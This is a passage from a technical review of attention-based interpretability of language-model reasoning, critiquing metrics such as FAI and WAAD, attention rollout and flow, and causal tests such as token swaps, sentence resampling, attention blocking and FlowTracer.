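The chance rate is high because each WAAD peak offers two positions for a match. The observed rate is higher in every row, so the two kinds of peak are probably connected. (The chance rates for mathematics and question answering are identical to two decimal places. As the rate depends on how many peaks each set of answers contains, one of them may be a copying error.)

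The connection is a modest tendency, however, not a cycle that the model repeats at each step. In the main experiment, 47% of FAI peaks didn't fall at or just after a WAAD peak. If a quarter of FAI peaks always did and the rest fell at random, the overall rate would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3687 = 52.7%, almost exactly the observed 53%. Li and colleagues also counted matches as a share of FAI peaks, so the figures don't show how many WAAD peaks have no anchor after them.

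The order of the peaks is better evidence. In the eight answers that Li and colleagues broke down by exact position, a WAAD peak came one token before the FAI peak about three times as often as one token after it. If the two scores rose together only because both respond to, say, rare words, this difference would not appear.

Grammar might put WAAD peaks one token before FAI peaks. English phrases often open with a function word followed by a content word, as in "of Raymond" or "than Aaron". If local heads attend further back at the start of a phrase, and later text attends mostly to names and numbers, this order will tend to appear in any English text. Punctuation should have the opposite effect, because a heavily attended full stop puts an FAI peak just before the WAAD peak at the start of the next sentence. Running the same analysis on a novel or news report that the model only reads,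 rather than generates, would show whether the order is related to reasoning.

### Why "planning" is an interpretation

Li and colleagues interpret a WAAD peak as a sign that the model is preparing the next step, but heads that are copying earlier text or are idle could also produce a peak.

The timing better fits a simpler account, in which the model looks back to retrieve information for the next token. Attention from the preplan token comes too late to help choose that token, but it can help choose the next one. In "Siobhan has 25", the attention row for "has" is the one that can help produce "25", which later steps then attend to. If the model fetches a number and writes it down, a WAAD peak should come one token before an FAI peak. Calling this planning suggests something that reaches further ahead, and it doesn't explain the many cases in which the two peaks fall on the same token.

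Bogdan and colleagues call a sentence "planning" because of what its text says, so the label doesn't show whether the model had already settled the later steps internally when it wrote the sentence. For example, "Let me compute each term" states a plan in either case.

Evidence for planning in the stronger sense would have to come from the model's internal vectors. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu (2026) asks how far these vectors encode a plan for the whole solution and how far they only support the move from one step to the next. A researcher could ask the same question about preplan tokens by training a simple classifier to predict, from the vector at each token, what the model will write ten or twenty tokens later. If preplan tokens prepare the coming step, the classifier should predict later text more accurately from their vectors than from those of equally uncertain tokens elsewhere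 in the same answer.

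## What attention weights leave out

WAAD and FAI use only attention weights, so a token with a high FAI may still have little effect on what the model writes.

### Large weights on short vectors

A token with a short value vector adds little to a head's output however much weight it gets, as the attention sink shows. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write what a head adds to the residual stream at position $i$ as

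$$\sum_{j} A_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

"Attention is Not Only a Weight" (Kobayashi et al., 2020) measures the contribution of token $j$ by the length of $A_{ij} f(x_j)$, not by the attention weight $A_{ij}$ alone. Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is that vector after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it.

In the previous section's example, a comma had an FAI of 0.0150 and the number "25" had 0.0148. Suppose the comma's transformed vector has a length of 0.5 and the number's has a length of 4. Multiplying each FAI by the length gives 0.0075 for the comma and 0.0592 for the number, so the number contributes about eight times as much, although the two stripes look the same.

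Kobayashi and colleagues compared the two measures on 992 Wikipedia passages in BERT. Special tokens, commas and full stops received large weights, as Clark and colleagues had reported, but they contributed little. Weight and length tended to cancel each other out, as the rank correlations between them show:

| Kind of token | Correlation between weight and length |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
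| Start-of-passage token | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

At least for BERT, this is evidence against Li and colleagues' suggestion that models gather information at punctuation marks. But the correlation for punctuation is fairly weak, so some commas and full stops may contribute as much as their weights suggest.

BERT also reduces the influence of common words through the length of their transformed vectors, which attention maps don't show. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while attention weight had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06).

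Anyone computing FAI could use these lengths instead of the weights, since the same pass through the model produces both. However, the lengths ignore direction. If two tokens contribute (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), each contribution has length 1.5, but their sum is zero.

### Positions that hold several tokens' information

Mixing between layers can also hide where information came from. Suppose that in the first layer of a model reading three tokens, the second token gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to itself, while the third attends only to itself. In the second layer, the third token gives 0.9 of its attention to the second and 0.1 to itself. Information about the first token then reaches the third position through the second, although the third token gives the first no attention in either layer.

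Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, estimate how much arrives this way. To account for the residual stream, they average each attention map $W$ with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the vector already at a position:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

They then multiply these matrices together, layer by layer, and call the result attention rollout. In the example, the third token's row in the second layer becomes (0, 0.45, 0.55). The second token's row in the first layer becomes (0.4, 0.6, 0), and the third's stays at (0, 0, 1). The rollout for the third token is

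$$0.45 \times (0.4,\ 0.6,\ 0) + 0.55 \times (0,\ 0,\ 1) = (0.18,\ 0.27,\ 0.55)$$

The first token gets 0.18 instead of zero, and the second gets 0.27 instead of 0.9. A related method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the most that could flow from each token.

Abnar and Zuidema tested all three measures on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each token in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the model's prediction changed. The table gives the rank correlation between that change and each measure, taken at the token from which the model makes its prediction:

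| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention was a good guide in the first layer but nearly useless in the middle layers. Li and colleagues took their training maps from the middle third of a much deeper network, where much of the mixing should already have happened.

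Rollout doesn't solve the problem for language models. On a version of BERT trained to classify the sentiment of sentences, none of the three measures correlated above 0.14 with a gradient-based measure of importance, which tracks how strongly the output responds to small changes in each input. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that in a model with a causal mask, rollout and flow will favour the first tokens. The attention sink makes this bias much stronger. If every later token gives the first token 60% of its attention, each layer moves 30% of the remaining rollout to the first token, where it stays. After ten layers, the first token has about 97% of the rollout.

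Rollout also leaves out value vectors and everything that happens outside attention. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrix describes, not for how the model's internal vectors change.

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) encountered the mixing problem in *LLMs Explain't* while looking for heads that link a word to its category, such as "Labradoodle" to "dog". By the middle layers, the vectors at each position no longer pointed in nearly the same direction as the original token vectors. They conclude that positions in later layers don't represent single words. That is slightly too strong, because a vector can change direction and still contain the information needed to identify its token.

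Abdelhalim and colleagues also found that attention maps still looked linguistically structured after they shuffled the token vectors, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions, which is more worrying for anyone who reads maps by eye. This is partly expected, because Cheng and colleagues had found that many heads that attend a fixed distance back keep their pattern on random tokens. Abdelhalim and colleagues describe the attention results in words and report no measure of how structured the disturbed maps were.

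### Computation outside attention

Attention maps don't show what a layer's feed-forward network does. Each layer usually applies this network after attention, to every position separately, and in GPT-2 it holds about two-thirds of the layer's parameters.

Feed-forward layers can make equal changes in attention have unequal effects. For example, a unit might output zero until its input passes 0.5, then output ten times the excess. If its input equals a head's weight on some token, raising that weight from 0.2 to 0.4 leaves the output at 0, but raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the output from 0 to 1.

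*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes a case in which attention was almost the same but the results differed. The model had instructions not to use a certain word, and sometimes used it anyway. On the prompts where most failures occurred, the banned word in the instruction received an average of 0.011 of the attention in failures and 0.012 in successes. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. These averages don't show what decided the outcome. The cause may have been outside attention, or in a few heads whose behaviour disappeared in the average over all heads.

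### Functions spread over several heads

The analysis so far has treated each head as a separate unit. In *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update from Anthropic's interpretability team, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues ask whether a model can spread one function over several heads. They call this attention superposition.

Suppose one head gives 0.6 of its attention to "25" and 0.4 to a comma. Another gives 0.1 to "25", 0.4 to the comma and 0.5 to the attention sink. If the second head writes the same kind of information as the first but with the opposite sign, their weights subtract:

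| | "25" | Comma | Sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second head | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Combined effect | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The sink's value vector is close to zero, so together the two heads read only the number. Neither head's attention map shows this, and averaging the maps makes the comma look more important than the number. Li and colleagues' group averages can't reveal such a pair either, because averaging can only add the heads' weights, not subtract them.

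To look for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a substitute for one attention layer of an 18-layer model. Each of the substitute's 100,000 features could combine the attention maps of all the layer's heads, with positive or negative factors. In a second version, each feature could use only one head. The second version usually needed two to four times as many active features to imitate the layer equally well, and its features were harder for people to interpret. Many features in the first version attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, so this kind of subtraction seems useful.

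In another test, they trained models to describe the value vectors of two layers, separately or together. Describing them together took about half as many active features to reach the same error, which suggests that a function can also span layers.

Jermyn and colleagues call the single-head comparison a "moderate update" towards superposition and ask readers to treat the work like early results shared at a lab meeting. If they are right about superposition, sorting heads by span could split a single function between the local and global groups.

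### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about what attention weights explain dates from 2019 and concerned text classifiers that are simple by today's standards. Most of them processed the words in sequence with a recurrent network, then used one or two layers of attention to combine the results into a decision.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Their models mostly failed both tests. On film reviews, attention had a correlation of about 0.44 with gradients and 0.34 with the effect of deleting each word, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients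 rose to about 0.67, which suggests that the correlation had been low partly because the recurrent network mixed information from different words.

In the second test, the researchers kept the trained model but set its attention weights by hand. For one negative review, the model's original weights had emphasized the word "waste". The researchers found other weights that emphasized "was" instead and left the prediction unchanged. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed the model's output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. One exception was a classifier used to detect diabetes from hospital notes. When it had predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights did change the result, probably because a few words were decisive.

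Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items from attention by setting their weights to zero and rescaling the rest. In some of their classifiers, the last attention layer usually weighted ten or fewer sentences. Even so, removing the most attended sentence left the decision unchanged in at least 84% of documents in each of four datasets. Redundancy explains some of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

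The weights did carry some information, however. On questions from Yahoo Answers, in 8.7% of cases, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision and removing a random one didn't. The reverse happened in 1.3%.

Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the decision changed, ranking them by either attention or gradients. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without that mixing, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better.

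In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the hand-set weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, and nothing showed that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Choosing new weights separately for each text also made it too easy to find some that worked. They added that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

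"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the classifiers needed attention. Giving every word equal weight lowered the score on one set of news articles only from 0.964 to 0.960. Changing the weights can't show much about attention in a model that barely uses it. The paper also tested retraining the same model from different random starting points, which alone changed the attention weights a good deal on some datasets.

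Next they trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the differences in attention were smaller than those that Jain and Wallace had found. Finally, they gave the weights from each model to a simple network that sees every word in isolation. Its scores (higher is better) were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review excerpts | Full film reviews |
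|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks, so they contain information about which words matter. The alternatives did much worse on three of the four, even though they came from models that made nearly the same predictions.

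The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that researchers shouldn't look to attention for the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. Jain and Wallace concede that the model may be unlikely to produce their alternative weights, and that several explanations may be valid at once. The remaining question is what "explanation" means. A plausible explanation makes sense to a reader, while a faithful one describes how the model reached its result. Li and colleagues' explanation is plausible because the intermediate results stand out when they colour tokens by FAI, but it must also be faithful to support their claim that anchor tokens organise the later reasoning.

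None of these experiments involved a language model that generates text, so the numbers don't carry over to such models, but the standard of evidence still applies. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, argue that researchers should use attention maps to form hypotheses and then test them by changing the model. This approach is sensible, though their review is unreliable on some details. For example, it lists positional heads among the least important in Voita and colleagues' study, where they were among the last to be removed from the translation model.

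### Raising attention to function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) studied language models' attention to function tokens, by which they mean articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. If attention to these tokens helps a model keep track of context, more attention should help further. To test this, they added a constant of up to 2 to the attention score of every function token before the softmax, in all layers and heads.

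With the largest constant, attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The effects on the four models were:

| Model | Random seeds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant gain |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant gain |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Up to 5.03 points worse |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | 1.6 points better at distances of 10–30 tokens, 0.3 worse at 40–90 |

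Dangal and Shakya judge the net effect on OPT-1.3B to be about zero and call their finding of harm to LLaMA-3.2-3B preliminary. They conclude that average attention mostly reflects what a model does rather than causing it.

The experiment is a useful warning, but its measurements of attention and of the outcome are hard to interpret. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so function tokens that held 30% of the weight in a row should then get 76%, far more than a rise of 16% or 24%. The starting values are also nearly the same as the averages for all tokens at that distance, so the figures may include content words that lost attention. The paper reports the outcome in percentage points of "degradation", but its only formula for degradation measures how attention falls with distance, not how well the model predicts.

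If increasing attention to function tokens doesn't improve a model's performance, that is also weak evidence that attention to them is useless. The model may already attend to a comma, for example, as much as is useful.

In a separate experiment, Dangal and Shakya added commas to the text. In GPT-2, with the target word 80 tokens away, the commas lowered its probability by 0.007, while the same number of random content tokens in random places lowered it by 0.029. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the commas improved prediction. At a distance of 50 tokens, they raised the target word 3,294 places in the model's ranking of about 128,000 possible tokens, compared with 280 for the random insertions.

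Dangal and Shakya say that the commas worked because they stood at clause boundaries, and their evidence is that commas at regular intervals helped less. But their rule for finding a boundary is crude, because it puts a comma between any two adjacent content words, which would turn "wooden chair" into "wooden, chair". The random tokens also went into different places from the commas, so the two conditions differ in both the position and the type of token.

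They explain the contrast between the two experiments by noting that a new comma gives the model another position at which to compute and store information, whereas extra attention only draws more on vectors that are already there. They cite earlier work by Meng and colleagues, which located factual associations in GPT models mainly in the feed-forward layers. The explanation is reasonable, but the contrast isn't so clean, because the attention experiment changed attention in every layer, which also changes the vectors that later layers read.

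Dangal and Shakya also gave the models four facts about people with invented names and tested whether the right name ranked above the other three. With the relevant fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84.0% of the time and LLaMA-3.2-1B 58.5%. LLaMA's attention falls faster with distance, so its lower score seems to fit the idea that a faster fall in attention means worse retrieval, though Dangal and Shakya count the result against that idea. Better evidence for their view is that both models improved as the relevant fact moved further back, while attention declined. Even this is uncertain, because moving the fact also changed the spacing between all four.

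Dangal and Shakya acknowledge several limits. They used only base models of up to 3.2 billion parameters, and English Wikipedia text of at most 512 tokens. Each LLaMA test of extra attention used only two seeds. They confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens. The absence of a benefit matters most at 40 to 90 tokens, where the sink might have absorbed the change.

### From "blueprint" to "regularity"

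Li and colleagues have made their wording more cautious. In their October 2025 abstract, they called attention a "mechanistic blueprint" of reasoning and the pattern of preplan and anchor tokens a "mechanism". In their ICML 2026 abstract, they call attention a "natural substrate" for interpreting reasoning and the pattern a "regularity". The new wording fits the evidence better, because a blueprint would have to specify how the model produces its reasoning, while calling the pattern a regularity only requires that the two kinds of peak occur together more often than they would by chance.

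The revision is incomplete, though, because the newer abstract still describes tokens that "exert broad downstream influence" and an anchor that "organizes subsequent reasoning". Testing either claim requires changing a token, or blocking attention to it, and checking whether the later text changes.

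## Testing whether a much-attended token steers the text that follows

Changing a token and blocking attention to it test different claims. If a model writes "how long" where it would have written "how much", the later text will probably change because the question is different. That could happen even if later tokens barely attended to the word. To show that the attention matters, a researcher has to leave the word in place and stop later tokens from attending to it. Li and colleagues changed tokens, and other researchers have tried blocking attention.

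### Replacing one token

Li and colleagues chose a position in an answer, listed the tokens the model considered most likely there, and made the model write each of them in turn. After each swap, the model finished the answer by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. They then compared the new continuation with the original, using the Jaccard similarity:

$$J = \frac{|S \cap S'|}{|S \cup S'|}$$

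Here $S$ and $S'$ are the sets of content words in the two continuations. $J$ is 1 if they use the same content words and 0 if they share none.

Over 70 mathematics problems, $J$ averaged 0.534 after swaps at high-FAI positions and 0.631 after swaps at low-FAI positions. If every continuation had 40 different content words, these averages would mean about 28 shared words after high-FAI swaps and 31 after low-FAI swaps. The difference is modest but consistent. The high-FAI swaps changed the text more in 87.14% of trials, which matches 61 out of 70, so the paper probably made one comparison per problem. Chance would almost never produce such an uneven split.

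One of the problems says that Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, that 4 yogurts cost $5.00, and asks for the cost over 30 days. The original answer begins "To determine how much Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days" and arrives at $75. These are the four swaps that Li and colleagues describe:

| FAI | Swap | Overlap | New continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | "much" to "long" | 0.255 | Works out how long $50 of yogurt would last and answers 20 days |
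| High | "much" to "many" | 0.383 | Counts the yogurts, divides them into sets of four and gets $75 |
| Low | "spends" to "will" | 0.946 | Takes the same steps and gets $75 |
| Low | "over" to "in" | 1.000 | Repeats the original text and gets $75 |

The first swap has a large effect, but later attention to "long" may contribute little to it. After "To determine how long Terry", the sentence has to be about a length of time, and the model adds a $50 budget that isn't in the problem. The wrong question is then written out in full, so later tokens can get it from the words that follow "long".

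The second swap shows that $J$ can't distinguish a change of wording from a change of reasoning. The new answer is correct and the arithmetic is nearly the same, but the overlap is only 0.383 because the model phrases the solution differently.

Li and colleagues conclude that FAI reflects something that "causally governs the model's planning and execution rhythm". Their experiment shows that the choice of token tends to matter more at high-FAI positions, but that could happen for any of several reasons.

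### What else could explain the difference

Position could affect the overlap in either direction. An early swap leaves more text in which differences can build up, but a late swap leaves fewer words, so each difference lowers the overlap more. If one of 40 words changes, $J$ is 39/41, or 0.95, but if one of four changes, it is 3/5, or 0.60. Li and colleagues counted FAI to the end of the answer, which gives late tokens higher scores, so some high-FAI swaps may have produced low overlap only because little text remained. In the yogurt problem all the swaps fall within the first nine tokens, so position probably explains little there.

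A more serious problem is that high-FAI tokens tend to appear at or just after WAAD peaks, where the model is less certain than usual about the next token. The most likely tokens there may lead to different sentences. Where the model is nearly certain, the alternatives are often small variations, like "in" for "over", or odd choices that it quickly recovers from. Swapping tokens at uncertain positions might therefore change the later text just as much even if their FAI were low.

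The effect of changing a token also depends on its type. Intermediate results often have a high FAI, and changing one should change whatever the model calculates from it. If the jewels answer said that Aaron had 24 jewels instead of 25, Siobhan would have 22. A preposition, however, usually has a near-synonym that leaves the solution intact.

A fairer test would pair each high-FAI position with a low-FAI position in the same answer. The two positions would have the same type of token, similar entropy and about the same amount of text after them, and their replacement tokens would be about equally probable.

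Even then, the test would show only that the word matters. The experiment also needs a condition in which the model keeps "much" but can't attend to it from positions more than, say, ten tokens later. If the answer changes, the later attention matters. The same condition with "long" would be just as informative. If the model still calculates how many days the yogurt will last, the words right after "long" are enough to pass on its effect.

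### Resampling a sentence

A swap at one position shows what happens after a particular alternative. Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model choose the alternatives and worked with whole sentences. For each sentence in a response, they generated 100 continuations that started with the sentence in place and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote something new there. They then compared the final answers in the two groups:

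$$D = \sum_a p_{\text{without}}(a)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Suppose 60% of continuations answer 19 and 40% answer 20 with the sentence, while 20% answer 19 and 80% answer 20 without it. Then $D$ is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4), or 0.33. It would be zero if the sentence made no difference.

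The model often writes nearly the same sentence again, especially when the sentence is a calculation. If 90 of the 100 new versions repeat the calculation, the answers in the two groups will be similar even if the calculation is essential. Bogdan and colleagues therefore used a separate small model to turn each sentence into a vector, and kept only the continuations whose new sentence was different enough from the original (a cosine similarity below 0.8, the median). This filter can leave too few continuations to compare, and they warn that estimates from fewer than about ten are unreliable.

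Earlier studies used a method that takes less compute: they interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer at once. That method mostly picks out calculations, since the model can't give the right answer before it has done them. Resampling picks out plans and expressions of doubt. In the problem about the number of bits in 66666, the model's chance of success fell as it pursued the wrong answer of 20, then rose sharply at the sentence that proposes converting the number to decimal. Forcing the model to answer did not reveal this turning point. The paper lists five alternatives the model wrote there. Two led to the right answer, and one of those also proposed converting to decimal.

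To compare these results with attention, Bogdan and colleagues also measured how each sentence affects each later one. The effect is the share of continuations that contain a close match for the later sentence when the earlier one is present, minus the share when it is not. In a problem about page numbers, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised by 0.32 the chance that the model would go through its steps again. For each sentence, they averaged the size of its effects on later sentences, leaving out the four right after it. Sentences that received more attention from receiver heads, which concentrate on a few earlier sentences, tended to have larger effects. The rank correlation averaged .22 and was positive in 18 of 20 responses.

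A correlation of .22 means that one ranking accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other, so attention from receiver heads is a poor guide to which sentences matter most. The correlation is weak partly because of noise. If a later sentence appears in about half of the continuations, an effect estimated from two groups of 100 has a standard error of 0.07. If the filter leaves only ten continuations in one group, the standard error is 0.17, as large as many of the effects.

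But a sentence's position in the response could also inflate the correlation, because it influences both scores. Repeating the comparison with randomly chosen heads would be a useful check. If their attention predicts a sentence's effect about as well, receiver heads are not special in this respect.

Resampling has the same limit as replacement. It changes the sentence and everything written after it, so it measures the sentence's total effect, including any effect that passes through the new text.

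### Blocking attention to a sentence

For their third method, Bogdan and colleagues left the text unchanged and stopped all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head. They used the KL divergence again to compare the model's predictions at each later token with its normal predictions, then averaged the logarithm of the divergence over each later sentence. This takes one pass through the model per sentence, whereas resampling takes hundreds of new continuations.

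Keeping the later words the same removes the effects of writing different text, but it can also hide real dependence, because those words may contain the same information. If the "25" in the jewels answer is blocked, the model can still work it out from the "20 + 5" just before it. Once "25" appears again in the next step, the model no longer needs the first one. The measured effect can therefore be small even when the model uses the information, because it is also available elsewhere.

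The blocking results agreed only loosely with resampling. The mean rank correlation over all pairs of sentences was .20, and the correlation was positive in 19 of 20 responses. For pairs fewer than five sentences apart, the mean was .34. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, given that resampling is noisy and blocking is meant to capture only direct effects. However, the effects measured by both methods probably fade with distance, which would produce some agreement by itself. Comparing only pairs the same number of sentences apart would remove that influence.

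They used the method to map the response about 66666. Blocking the sentence where the model questions the answer of 20 bits, for example, noticeably affects the later sentence where it finds 19 and the one where it explains the discrepancy. These links are plausible, but the transcript's 74 sentences form 2,701 pairs, and it would be easy to find a few plausible links among that many.

Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge that blocking makes the model process inputs unlike any it saw in training. Attention sinks make this worse. Suppose a head gives 0.5 of its attention to a full stop that adds almost nothing to the head's output, and 0.3 and 0.2 to two ordinary tokens. Blocking the full stop before the softmax, as the causal mask blocks later tokens, raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4 and roughly doubles the head's output.

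Blocking an idle token can thus change the model's predictions, and the change will tend to be larger the more attention the token had. They also found a correlation of .19 between a sentence's receiver-head score and the effect of blocking it, but this is hard to interpret because some correlation would be likely even if the highest-scoring sentences held no useful information. A cleaner test would set the value vectors of the chosen tokens to zero and leave the attention weights unchanged. This would remove the tokens' contribution without making the rest of the head's output larger.

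*Beyond the Opening* (2026) shows how to separate the effect of a word from the effect of attention to it. It studies the first word of a model's reasoning, such as "First" or "Okay", which influences how long the reasoning will be. One experiment blocks attention to that word, but only at sensitive positions, where the choice of opening word clearly changes the next prediction. Another keeps the opening word but, at those positions, draws the next token from the predictions the model would have made after the other opening word.

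When the text actually opened with "First", borrowing predictions from "Okay" made the reasoning longer, and borrowing from "First" when it opened with "Okay" made it shorter. This held for three models on two sets of mathematics problems. Borrowing at sensitive positions had a larger effect than borrowing at regular intervals, although it intervened less often. The paper concludes that later attention to the first word helps sustain that word's effect on length. A similar experiment on "much" in the yogurt problem would test the claim about anchor tokens far more directly than a swap does.

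### Deleting a sentence

Another option is to delete a sentence and keep everything after it. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure how much less probable each later sentence becomes when an earlier one is missing. Like blocking, this takes one pass per sentence and examines a single fixed text. Resampling instead tests what the model would tend to write.

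They compared deletion with the blocking method on four reasoning models and five datasets. For each sentence, they removed the earlier sentences that a method ranked highest, up to 20% of them, and measured how far the sentence's log-probability fell. These are the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, where a higher score means a better ranking:

| How the earlier sentences were ranked | Score |
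|---|---|
| Deleting each one | 216.7 |
| Blocking attention to each one | 181.8 |
| Asking a language model, with the best prompt | 153.5 |
| Zeroing attention to each one in a single layer | 111.4 |

Deletion did better than blocking in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. But the scoring also worked by deleting sentences, so it favours a ranking made by deletion. If Wei and colleagues had scored the methods by blocking attention to the top-ranked sentences, the order might have been different.

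Blocking one layer still lets information reach later tokens through the others, which would help explain the poor result for a single layer. But that version also replaced the rest of the network with a much shallower one to save computation, and this may account for part of the gap.

Deleting one sentence at a time also underestimates the importance of repeated information. If two sentences both state that Aaron has 25 jewels, the model can still get that fact from one when the other is deleted, so both look unimportant. Wei and colleagues tried adding deletions of random pairs, which raised the score only from 216.7 to 218.6. However, their model of the effects adds up the contribution of each sentence, so it can't represent cases where deleting both matters much more than deleting either one alone.

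### Following paths to the answer

A token can also matter because it passes information to another token that the answer attends to. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) try to capture this in *How Does Reasoning Flow?* by tracing attention from the question to the answer. Several of them also worked on the paper that introduced FAI. Their method, FlowTracer, averages the attention maps of many heads into one and treats it as a network. Each token $i$ is linked to each later token $k$, weighted by the attention $W_{ik}$ that $k$ gives to $i$.

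The raw weights are unsuitable for tracing a flow. The attention a token gives adds up to 1, but the attention it receives can add up to almost anything, so a flow would grow or shrink from step to step. Many links also lead to text that the answer never uses. FlowTracer deals with both problems by working backwards from the answer. It gives each answer token a score $h$ of 1 and every other token the score

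$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k)$$

which is high if strong paths lead from the token to the answer. It then rescales each link:

$$W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

The rescaled links out of a token always add up to 1, because the numerators add up to $h(i)$.

Take four tokens from the jewels problem, in this order: "5" from the question, "25" and a comma from the working, and the answer "23". With made-up attention weights, the comma has an $h$ of 0.10, since its only link is to the answer. "25" has 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.50, and "5" also comes to 0.50. The links are then:

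| Link | Attention | Attention × $h$ of the later token | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5" to "25" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| "5" to the comma | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| "5" to "23" | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| "25" to the comma | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| "25" to "23" | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| The comma to "23" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Suppose one unit of flow starts at "5". "25" receives 0.60 of it. The comma receives 0.10 directly and 0.60 × 0.10 through "25", for a total of 0.16. All of the flow ends at "23". The comma attended to "5" almost as strongly as "25" did, but it carries much less of the flow because the answer hardly attends to it. In a real problem, FlowTracer divides the starting unit equally among the question's tokens.

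The method improves on FAI by ignoring attention that doesn't lead to the answer, but it relies on attention weights alone, so a full stop with a tiny value vector can count as a major route. It can also count paths with more steps than the model has layers, because it merges the layers into one map. As with WAAD, the timing can be off by one row unless the answer region includes the token before "23".

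Dong and colleagues tested the scores by blocking attention to 20% of the tokens and having Qwen3-4B-Base generate again. On GSM8K, the results were:

| Tokens blocked | Answer changed | Correctness reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The 20% with the most flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| A random 20% | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| The 20% with the least flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

This is better evidence than the replacement test, because it interferes with attention directly and includes a random baseline. The high-flow tokens clearly matter more than the others. Dong and colleagues call the effect of blocking random tokens minimal, but it changed nearly three answers in ten.

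The first two columns of figures are also hard to reconcile. A correct answer that changes to a different number becomes wrong and should count as a reversal, yet 31% of answers changed without a reversal when the high-flow tokens were blocked. Either those answers were wrong both before and after, or the comparison counted changes of format, such as "75" instead of "75.00". Reversals are therefore the safer measure. They are much rarer but show a sharper contrast, since blocking high-flow tokens causes more than three times as many as blocking random ones.

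The three sets contain equal numbers of tokens but probably don't receive equal amounts of attention. A token must have strong links to later text to count as high-flow, so blocking high-flow tokens disturbs more of each row in the attention maps. A better control would be a random set of tokens that receives the same total attention. It would also be worth blocking the 20% of tokens with the highest FAI, to see whether tracing whole paths finds anything that a simple average misses.

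### When the busiest tokens are punctuation

The tokens that carry the most flow are typically punctuation marks, line breaks, mathematical operators and recurring variable names, while nouns and verbs tend to carry little. In training, emphasising only the delimiters gave most of the benefit of emphasising all the high-flow tokens.

This doesn't fit well with the idea of a semantic anchor, which Li and colleagues describe as a definition, an intermediate result or a decision that later reasoning returns to. A full stop has no such meaning. Replacing it with a semicolon would probably change little, but blocking attention to it might change the answer. The two tests can therefore pick out different tokens. Replacement shows where the choice of token matters, while blocking shows which positions later tokens depend on, whatever token is there.

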